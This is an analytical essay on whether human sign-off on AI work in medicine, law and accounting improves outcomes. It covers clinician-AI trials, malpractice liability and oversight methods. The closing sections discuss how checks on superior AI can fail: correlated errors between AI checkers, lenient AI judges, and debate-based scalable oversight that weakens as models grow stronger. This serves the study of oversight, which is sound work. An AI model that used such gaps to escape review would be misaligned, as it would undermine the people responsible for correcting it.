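The best-known of those results, now dated, comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

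The physicians asked GPT-4 whatever they liked rather than reviewing its finished answers. Eight of the 50 had never used it, while the researchers had carefully refined the prompt for the AI working alone. Clinicians had also selected and summarized the facts in each case, so the AI did not have to get them from a patient. Goh and colleagues warned against reading the result as support for using AI without oversight.

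A later trial suggests that better collaboration between clinicians and AI can recover much of the loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians used a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment and then set out where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. They scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when the clinician did, clearly better than the 75 percent scored by clinicians with ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from either team, so the trial gave no sign that adding a clinician improved the AI's answers.

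*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, which is a small gap. When people were better than the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

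In two of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. On the reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

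Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer working alone would be right in 800, and their errors are independent. Only the AI would be right in 180 cases, and only the reviewer in 80. If the reviewer overruled the AI in every disagreement, the number of right answers would fall from 900 to 800. If the reviewer could always tell who was right, it would rise to 980. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still improve its answers, but needs to recognize the minority of disagreements in which to overrule it.

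The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at the experiments from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes that the team's small audits missed. But the pattern has appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, so it is probably real, at least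 for the tasks researchers tend to test.

AI alone also did better than physicians on real patients' records. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians, using the records of emergency patients in Boston. Other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. The final version, published in *Science* in April 2026, covered 76 cases. At initial triage, o1 was right or nearly right in 67 percent of them, compared with 50 and 55 percent for the two physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

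The AI's lead shrank as more information came in. In the preprint, it was 11 points over the better physician at triage and 4 points by the time patients were admitted. The team also reported that an early version of o1 scored 86 percent on five cases about treatment decisions, while physicians using GPT-4 had scored 41 percent. Because those physicians used an older model, the comparison can't show what a physician would add to o1. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the emergency task was producing a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". The o1 model dates from 2024, and today's models are much stronger.

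### The claim that AI alone will win

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the August 2026 *JAMA* essay that the AMA's John Whyte disputed. They predict from the findings above that once AI is consistently better at a task, a physician who stays to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They identify five tasks at which AI rivals or beats physicians: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Owens quotes them as expecting autonomous AI to be ready in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

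The evidence cited to show that AI beats physicians is broad. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 16 percent of a 302-case subset. In another, a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did. But those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), and few patients are treated by doctors working under those conditions.

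The second step, from AI beating physicians to AI beating physicians who use AI, relies largely on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. That is evidence that the physician adds nothing to accuracy, but not that the physician makes the answer less accurate. The 2024 meta-analysis supports this stronger claim, though it covers far more than medicine.

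Emanuel and co-authors blame deskilling and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. Algorithm aversion raises *f*, while automation bias lowers *c*. A reviewer can show both biases, dismissing good advice that seems unfamiliar and accepting bad advice that sounds right. Training reviewers to be more skeptical may therefore raise both *c* and *f*, and only a trial would show whether patients benefited.

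The authors have relevant interests. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI health-care company that Neal Khosla runs. Both companies could gain if states stopped requiring physicians to approve AI's work. The essay includes substantial caveats: most of the evidence comes from simulations, some recent studies still find physicians as good or better, and AI can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies. It concludes that AI alone may soon provide better care, a prospect that is "unsettling but seems probable", as quoted by epocrates.

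### Better notes, same outcomes

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, replied to the essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Hospitals often measure processes, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, because outcomes are harder to measure. Ranji points out that in decades of efforts to improve hospitals, better scores on these measures have often failed to produce better care. Most studies in which AI beats physicians also measure processes, such as choosing a test or naming a disease.

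Ranji's example is a trial of a language model in live care at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI checker. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that physicians do elsewhere. The checker read their notes and raised a red alert when it classified a decision as potentially harmful. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025.

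With the AI, officers were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show a clear benefit for patients. Treatment seldom failed in either group, which would make an effect hard to detect even if the tool were useful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, covered 39,849 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

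Experts examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 percent of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. In 72 percent of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision to follow the advice or not was unjustified. An AI acting alone might have done better for these patients, or the officers might have known things about them that weren't in the notes. The trial can't show which is true because it had no group in which AI acted alone.

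Ranji's argument applies equally to sign-off, which is also a process. A hospital can count how many AI decisions a physician approved, but that count doesn't show whether the approvals helped patients. Both sides need trials that compare patient outcomes under AI alone, AI with review, and ordinary care.

### Signing at high volume

The reviewers in most of these experiments had several minutes for each case, but they may have far less at work. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses, and doctors signed the rejections in batches.

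At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours. Cigna objected that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care, but patients could still be left with the bill. The software used simple matching rather than modern AI, so the doctors could not have signed that quickly because its reasoning impressed them. This makes the case more useful as a warning. The doctors' *c* and *f* must both have been close to zero, so the rejections were only as accurate as the software.

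Reviewers with no financial reason to approve also miss defects when they are rushed. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a California court must check the creditor's papers before ruling for the creditor. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 randomly chosen requests for these rulings. The court had approved all of them, including six with defects that should have stopped the case, such as a debt too old to sue over.

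### Lawyers and accountants

The same researchers ran one of the few experiments in which human review appeared to improve on AI. They built an assistant that checks debt cases against seven legal requirements and links each conclusion to the passage or table it relied on. They trained 66 law students and gave them up to ten minutes per case, with or without the assistant.

| | Average accuracy across the seven requirements |
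|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| AI alone | 93% |
| Students with AI | 94% |

Students working with the AI assistant did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They were also 26 percent faster than students without the assistant. They caught most of its wrong conclusions but accepted some. The trial shows that a better AI doesn't necessarily make a reviewer useless, but it doesn't show how busy attorneys would do, because the students were beginners and had more than twice the time that court staff get.

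Most other comparisons in law measure AI without a reviewer. In early 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that lawyers beat AI tools at editing contracts and at research in securities filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. By October, it had tested three legal AI products and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law, according to its *Industry Reports* page. All four did better than the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, LawNext reported in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). In another comparison, law professors generally preferred AI's answers on contract law to their colleagues', but they were judging which answer would help students more, not which was correct. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which describes that study, argues that a lawyer can't judge from a handful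 of such tests how well a tool will work on the case at hand.

Complete legal tasks remain much harder for AI than single questions. On Legal Research Bench, which counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, the success rate rose from 48 percent in July 2026 to 55 percent in October, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). On a different test, the best general model met about 83 percent of the individual criteria, but a model that met each of ten independent criteria 83 percent of the time would meet all ten in only about 16 percent of tasks. By this strict standard, legal research is still well within the range where review helps. At 55 percent accuracy, the reviewer from the opening example would raise the share of fully correct work to about 70 percent.

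There is less evidence in accountancy. AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the software company Penrose, compared AI agents with a CPA at keeping one real company's books. The best agents stayed close to the CPA's figures in the early months, but their errors accumulated over the year. A reviewer who accepted each month's small discrepancy would eventually have approved books with a large one. Those models are now old, and newer tests are harder. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) has AI close a month's books from a company's own files, and cites a survey in which 277 accountants said that AI improved the quality of their work. People are poor judges of whether AI improves their work, and the Pakistani physicians who followed bad advice may be an example.

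*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) has 45 tasks in which AI completes the spreadsheets that junior auditors usually fill in, and 45 in which it reviews them. Licensed accountants prepared or checked the reference answers. According to the benchmark's documentation, a spreadsheet with a passing score can still contain errors that the grading doesn't cover. A partner who signs the audit is responsible for those errors too. The benchmark measures how well AI does the work, but an accountancy board would also need to know how often the partner catches the AI's mistakes.

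### When review does help

Reviewers do best when they know something the AI doesn't. For example, a physician who has examined the patient may have information the AI lacks. Vaccaro's team found in a 2026 analysis that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because someone who takes the patient's history or visits the warehouse adds new evidence rather than a second opinion on the same evidence.

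It also helps if the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer knew the right answer in 80 of the AI's 100 errors. If the reviewer had found the same cases difficult and gotten all 100 wrong too, overruling the AI could have introduced errors but not corrected any. A license doesn't show whether a reviewer's mistakes differ from the AI's. An employer could find out by having reviewers answer a sample of cases before they see the AI's answers, and then comparing the errors.

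Reviewers also need time, but how much depends on what the AI gives them. The law students' accuracy improved most on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. The assistant showed them the line, and they could confirm it faster than they could have found it themselves. But a link can't show reviewers a page the AI overlooked, so they also need enough time to search the parts of the file it didn't cite.

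## Who answers when a signed AI output is wrong?

Even a reviewer who catches no errors could be worth having, because a person injured by AI needs someone to question, report or sue. Humayun Chaudhry, head of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), made this point in November 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News. He said that when AI takes over work that only licensed physicians used to do, patients have a right to know who is responsible for the decision and whom to pursue if it goes wrong.

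### One bad prescription

Suppose a clinic's AI system recommends a common antibiotic for a bladder infection. The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect the antibiotic makes much stronger. The AI doesn't warn of this because the clinic's software sent it a medication list from before the patient started warfarin. A doctor who has about a minute for each approval signs the recommendation without asking what else the patient takes. A week later the patient has severe internal bleeding, which costs $300,000 in treatment and lost wages.

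The medical board can act against the doctor, since relying on the AI alone may fall short of the duties FSMB (2024) set out. The board could reprimand the doctor, require training or restrict the license. These measures might protect future patients, but they don't compensate this patient. The board usually has no power over the clinic or the company that made the AI.

The patient can seek money from the doctor by suing for malpractice. The patient must show that the doctor's work fell below the standard of care and that this caused the bleeding. The claim is strong because doctors learn about this interaction in training and one question would have revealed it.

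But suppose the doctor did ask, and the patient forgot to mention warfarin. The doctor may then have acted reasonably and owe nothing, even though the signature and the injury are the same. Malpractice law compensates patients for injuries caused by carelessness, not for every wrong decision, so a signature gives the patient someone to sue but doesn't guarantee payment.

The patient can also sue the clinic. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, though many doctors are independent contractors. The clinic may have been careless itself, since it sent the AI an old medication list and gave the doctor a minute per case. It could probably have done more than the doctor to prevent the injury.

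A product liability claim against the developer is harder. The patient could argue that a well-designed system would have asked about other drugs when its list was months old. But American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, and federal law blocks many state claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, said it is also hard to prove fault inside an opaque model and to divide responsibility when several companies built it (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). A European Union directive does count software as a product, and it covers products sold after December 9, 2026.

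The doctor's signature can make a claim against the developer even harder to win. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If the antibiotic system came with a similar agreement and the doctor had been careful, the patient might recover nothing from the doctor or the developer. The developer could not have used that defense if no doctor had approved the output.

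Hospitals can negotiate better terms with AI developers, but patients have no part in that negotiation. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation by NSO, which sells malpractice insurance to health professionals, advises buyers to bargain for adequate developer insurance, a promise to cover the buyer's losses, and an exemption from the disclaimers in the terms of use.

### The moral crumple zone

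*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple so that the passengers survive. Blaming the operator can similarly protect the technology and its maker.

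One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

The AMA now makes much the same argument about doctors. It holds that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how the AI is developed and used (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which a physician may have no way to verify.

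Someone blamed for an AI's mistake is in a crumple zone only if they had little power to prevent it. The lawyers whom judges fined for invented citations were not in one, because they could have looked up each case in a minute or two. The doctor in the antibiotic example is somewhere in between, free to ask about other drugs but unable to fix the medication list or the schedule.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

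If Elish's idea describes malpractice cases well, doctors would get almost as much blame for a mistake when an AI made it too. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

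| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |

The last two rows are too close to distinguish reliably, so radiologists got little protection from an AI that had made the same mistake. This fits Elish's idea. However, the largest effect came from overruling an AI that was right, a decision the radiologist did control. Participants were more lenient about overruling the AI when the researchers told them how often it raised false alarms.

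An earlier experiment fits the idea less well. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer described an injured patient to 2,000 American adults, varying what the AI had recommended and whether the physician followed it. Physicians faced less blame for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. Those who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

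Both experiments suggest that doctors take a legal risk when they disagree with AI. Suppose jurors judged drug approvals as Bernstein's participants judged the brain bleed. A doctor who wrongly overruled the AI would lose 73 percent of the resulting lawsuits, and one who wrongly agreed with it would lose 50 percent. If both mistakes were equally harmful and equally likely to lead to a lawsuit, the doctor would need to be about 59 percent sure that the AI was wrong for overruling it to be legally safer. A doctor who was only 55 percent sure would be legally safer agreeing with the AI, even though overruling it would be better for the patient.

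The FSMB's policy adds to this pressure by requiring physicians to record why they rejected a recommendation. The standard of care may add more. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen argued that physicians were then safest giving standard care, whatever an AI recommended. But once consulting AI becomes part of standard care, ignoring it can be negligent. A liability rule meant to make reviewers careful could then lead them to agree with the AI more often.

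Participants in these experiments read a short description and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from experts and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also end without a verdict, but the results still matter for them because lawyers and insurers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do.

### Dividing responsibility by control

The AMA has for some time opposed placing all the responsibility on doctors. In 2024 its then president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, objected to the FSMB's new policy and to a federal rule on discrimination by algorithms. He complained that under the federal rule "you, solely the clinician, are liable now" and wanted responsibility to fall on whoever could best reduce the harm, Law360 reported. Medical Economics quoted an earlier AMA promise to keep physicians' liability limited and consistent with "current legal approaches to medical liability", but the AMA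 now wants new laws.

In an October 29 brief on liability, the AMA proposed that responsibility depend on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent or reduce harm, according to Nonalgorithmic, a physician's blog. Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can "meaningfully exercise". *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can make a hospital pay the vendor's legal losses, which would undo any division of responsibility based on control.

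In the antibiotic case, the clinic would answer for the old list and the rushed review, the developer for a system that didn't check the list's age, and the doctor for not asking about it. This division seems fair, but the patient would have to find out who knew what, and each defendant would have a reason to blame the other two.

The AMA went further two weeks later. Bettelheim reported that it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors caused by products they require doctors to use.

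Most cases could depend on what "as intended" means. If the developer's instructions require doctors to verify every medication list, the doctor in the example misused the product and has no protection. If the instructions don't mention verification, the law might excuse a doctor who skipped an obvious question. Developers write the instructions, so they would have a strong incentive to require checks that few doctors have time to do. A legislature could prevent this by protecting only doctors who made the checks a reasonable physician would make in the time available, but that is close to the existing test for malpractice.

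Legislators could also pass the protection for doctors without the insurance requirement. In a state where license agreements protect developers, patients would then be worse off than they are now. To show that a product was defective, an injured patient's lawyer would need data from monitoring the AI's performance. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for that monitoring, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk.

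The AMA and the FSMB have since moved closer together. On November 12 they published *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, which the AMA describes as an examination of physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care. It grew out of a forum they held in Washington in September. According to Yam News, they concluded that existing licensing, regulation and negligence law were not designed with AI in mind and need updating. Their priorities are to establish clinical guidelines, clarify where assistance ends and the practice of medicine begins, and reform malpractice liability. These are the right problems to address, but it is still unclear who would pay in the antibiotic case.

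### Making the company answer

The Cicero Institute's model act would make the company that runs a licensed AI service a health-care provider. When a patient relies on the service, "a provider–patient relationship exists", so the patient could sue the company much as they would sue a doctor. The physician the company names as medical director would have no "per-se professional liability" for the AI's outputs. This probably means that the director wouldn't be liable merely for holding the position, but could be liable for ignoring reports of dangerous advice.

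Nonalgorithmic objects that software would make the decision while the director, the only physician in the arrangement, is shielded from liability for it. But holding the director responsible for thousands of decisions they never saw would create the crumple zone that Elish described. The shield is reasonable if the company can pay, although the act's damages cap would leave some patients with part of the loss.

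Insurance determines whether the company can pay. If an AI causes one $300,000 injury in every 100,000 prescriptions, full compensation costs $3 per prescription, before the insurer's expenses. Three minutes of review by a doctor paid $120 an hour costs $6. If the AI becomes ten times safer, compensation falls to 30 cents per prescription, but review still costs $6. Review can also prevent injuries, which compensation alone doesn't do. However, an insurer that charges more for dangerous systems gives companies a reason to make them safer.

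Insuring an AI is different from insuring a doctor because one fault in an AI can injure many people at once. A common malpractice policy for a physician pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, which would cover ten injuries at $300,000 each. If a faulty update caused 200 such injuries before anyone noticed, the losses would be $60 million. The $50,000 bond in the Cicero act would cover a sixth of one injury, so the protection would depend almost entirely on how much malpractice insurance the state required. Companies may struggle to buy enough. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business coverage.

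Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic, the company in Utah's renewal trial, had bought malpractice insurance for its AI. But a liability policy pays only what the insured company owes. If a court had enforced the malpractice waiver in Doctronic's terms of service, the insurer might have had nothing to pay. Insurance requirements therefore need an accompanying rule that patients can't waive their claims.

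| Approach | Who answers for the bleeding | Main gap for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| AMA brief | The clinic, the developer and the doctor, each for what they controlled | Proving each one's share |
| Cicero act | The licensed company | The cap on damages during the trial period |
| Insurance bought by the AI company | The company's insurer, up to the policy limit | No payment unless the company is legally liable |

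### What a signature is worth to the injured person

Even before AI, having a named doctor to sue rarely led to compensation. A. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence had filed one. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims and found that they were resolved an average of five years after the injury. For every dollar that patients received, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other costs. About a quarter of the claimants injured by medical error got nothing.

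A licensed and insured company could compensate people better if the law made it pay for injuries its AI caused, even when no one was careless. The United States has a similar system for vaccines. It taxes a vaccine 75 cents for each disease it prevents and uses the money to compensate people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. AI companies could pay a similar charge on each prescription, though someone would still have to decide whether the AI or the illness caused the harm.

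Companies can also sign for professional work, as accounting firms do with audit opinions. An AI company could name an officer who must explain failures to a regulator and can lose a license for hiding them, much as the English AI law firm Garfield has named solicitors. That officer would have more control over the medication lists the AI receives than a doctor who approves one prescription a minute.

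The company would find it harder to replace a doctor who knows the patient, because after an injury many people want an honest account from someone who was there. A doctor who examined the patient and discussed the treatment can give that account, but one who spent a minute on the file can add little to the company's records.

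## How oversight could work once AI outperforms its reviewers

Even when a company is responsible for its AI's mistakes, somebody still has to find them, and that becomes harder once the AI is more accurate than the people checking it.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, and is right 99 percent of the time, while the doctor reviewing its answers would be right 90 percent of the time working alone. If their errors are independent, the AI will be right in 11 of every 12 disagreements. A doctor who knows only these track records and the two answers should defer every time, which makes the review pointless. To do better, the doctor needs something besides the answer, such as a fact that isn't in the file or a line of reasoning to check.

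Even an official answer key can be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined 152 test questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had made a real error on four. On the other 148, the fault lay in the question, the answer key or the grading. Many of these faults were trivial, such as software rejecting a correct formula because it was written differently in the key. The physicists also didn't look for wrong answers that graders had accepted. They could settle each dispute by reworking the physics, whereas a doctor often can't settle a disputed diagnosis until the illness has run its course.

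### Worse on average, better on some cases

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall may still be better at some kinds of cases. In a study of virtual urgent care reported by HIT Consultant, physicians rated an AI's recommendations as better than the treating doctors' in 20.8 percent of cases and worse in 11.3 percent. Following the AI in every case would have given about one patient in nine a worse recommendation. The doctors were better at adapting to what patients told them during the visit.

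Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the study covered simple complaints, that the physician raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and that the AI made no recommendation in 21 percent of cases because its confidence was too low. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the pattern is plausible.

A clinic can benefit from doctors' strengths only if it knows in advance which cases they handle better than the AI. If doctors do better when a patient's story changes halfway through, for example, the clinic can send those patients to a doctor. But no rule can pick out the AI's errors if they are scattered unpredictably. Regulators therefore need test results for each type of case, and could end the review of individual cases one type at a time.

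### Checking a random sample

Sampled review mainly measures an AI's error rate. If a share *p* of outputs contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A regulator who finds no serious error in *n* cases can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Cases checked, no serious error found | Upper limit if reviewers recognize every error | Upper limit if they miss half | Time at three minutes per case |
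|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1,500 hours |

A system that handles a million cases a year with a serious error rate of 0.01 percent would make 100 serious errors a year. One reviewer needs most of a year to check enough cases to rule out a higher rate, and a single error in that sample raises the highest rate that can't be ruled out by more than half.

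Reviewers who miss half the errors have in effect checked half as many cases, so the upper limit their sample sets on the AI's error rate doubles. If they never recognize some kind of error, such as one caused by a fact missing from the file, the sample sets no limit on how often that error occurs. A regulator can estimate what share of errors reviewers miss by planting known errors among the cases.

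A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group of drugs. If reviewers find no errors in 300 cases spread evenly over ten groups, each group has only 30 cases, and its error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Utah avoids much of this problem by requiring physicians to review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs.

Sampling helps a weaker reviewer mainly by leaving more time to investigate each objection. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in one case in 1,000, and reviewers recognize half of these errors but also object to 1 percent of the right answers. In 30,000 cases, they will raise 15 correct objections and about 300 false ones. Nobody can tell which are correct in three minutes each, but a panel of specialists could spend an hour on every one, order more tests or call the patient. A clinic couldn't do that for every objection if reviewers checked a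 million cases.

### Sending disagreements to a person

Escalation concentrates human effort on cases where two judgments differ. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes a test of an AI agent that sorts readings from patients whom clinicians monitor remotely. The agent rated 105 cases as more urgent than most of the clinicians did. Two physicians independently regraded the 17 cases with the widest gaps. The researchers didn't send them the cases with smaller gaps, because clinicians gave the same case identical ratings only about 60 percent of the time. A clinic that escalated every difference would spend much of its time on cases where physicians disagree among themselves. A clinic would also need to escalate cases that the AI rated as less urgent than a person did, since those patients might get no treatment.

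Oversight takes less work when software picks the cases for people to review, but not when a person has to rate every case first. The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with about 106,000 women, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram's risk, and radiologists in the AI group generally did a second reading only when the score was high. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 percent less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, which suggests that the radiologists weren't missing more of the dangerous ones. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

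Escalation fails when both judgments are wrong in the same way, because then there is no disagreement to notice. It also fails when people receive too many referrals to take them seriously. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of computer alerts about medication, depending on the study. It argues that these overrides are useful data because each records what a clinician preferred for a particular patient. That is a good reason to keep records of them, but someone would have to follow up on what happened to the patients to learn whether the clinicians were right.

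### A second AI as checker

A second AI can check every output at little cost, as one already does in Utah's renewal trial. This helps less when the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors. A checker that catches 90 percent of them lets 10 through. If the checker misses 60 of the errors because it makes the same mistakes, and catches 90 percent of the other 40, it lets 64 through.

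AI models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those models are now old, but better ones may not reduce the overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. A regulator should at least require a checker from a different company and test whether it catches errors that the first system actually made.

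In studies of medical AI, AI judges have been both too lenient and too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges all approved the same 31 responses, but one clinician rejected about a quarter of them and another about a sixth. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an AI judge rated 50 percent of another AI's clinical decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 percent in the clinicians' reference ratings. Some unsafe decisions came in cases where the final diagnosis was correct, so a judge that checked only the diagnosis would have missed them. The study also found that feedback corrected the AI's errors only when the feedback had clinical content, so just telling an AI to look again is a weak safeguard. Even the corrected version could carry new risks.

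Clinicians aren't a fixed standard either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations, in which three urologists used the same guidelines to judge an AI auditor's warnings. They agreed so little about which warnings mattered that the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion counted as correct. The paper suggests separating questions that have a right answer, such as whether a medical note kept an instruction about when to seek emergency care, from questions that don't always have one, such as whether the note is complete enough. When there is no right answer, a checker can only be expected to stay within the range of clinicians' opinions. A licensing body would have to sort its own rules this way before it could automate any checking.

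### Helping a weaker judge

Computer scientists use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposal is debate, in which AI models argue for competing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. It relies on the idea that recognizing a flaw someone else points out is easier than finding it alone.

The results are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. Weaker AI models had mixed results as judges, and some did worse after the debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. This helped the weakest judges more than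 debate did, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

No licensing body could rely on judges who are wrong 42 percent of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger, which suggests that these methods weaken when regulators would need them most. For now, debate makes more sense as an aid for specialists judging a few escalated cases than as a replacement for them.

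### Outcomes, incidents and suspension

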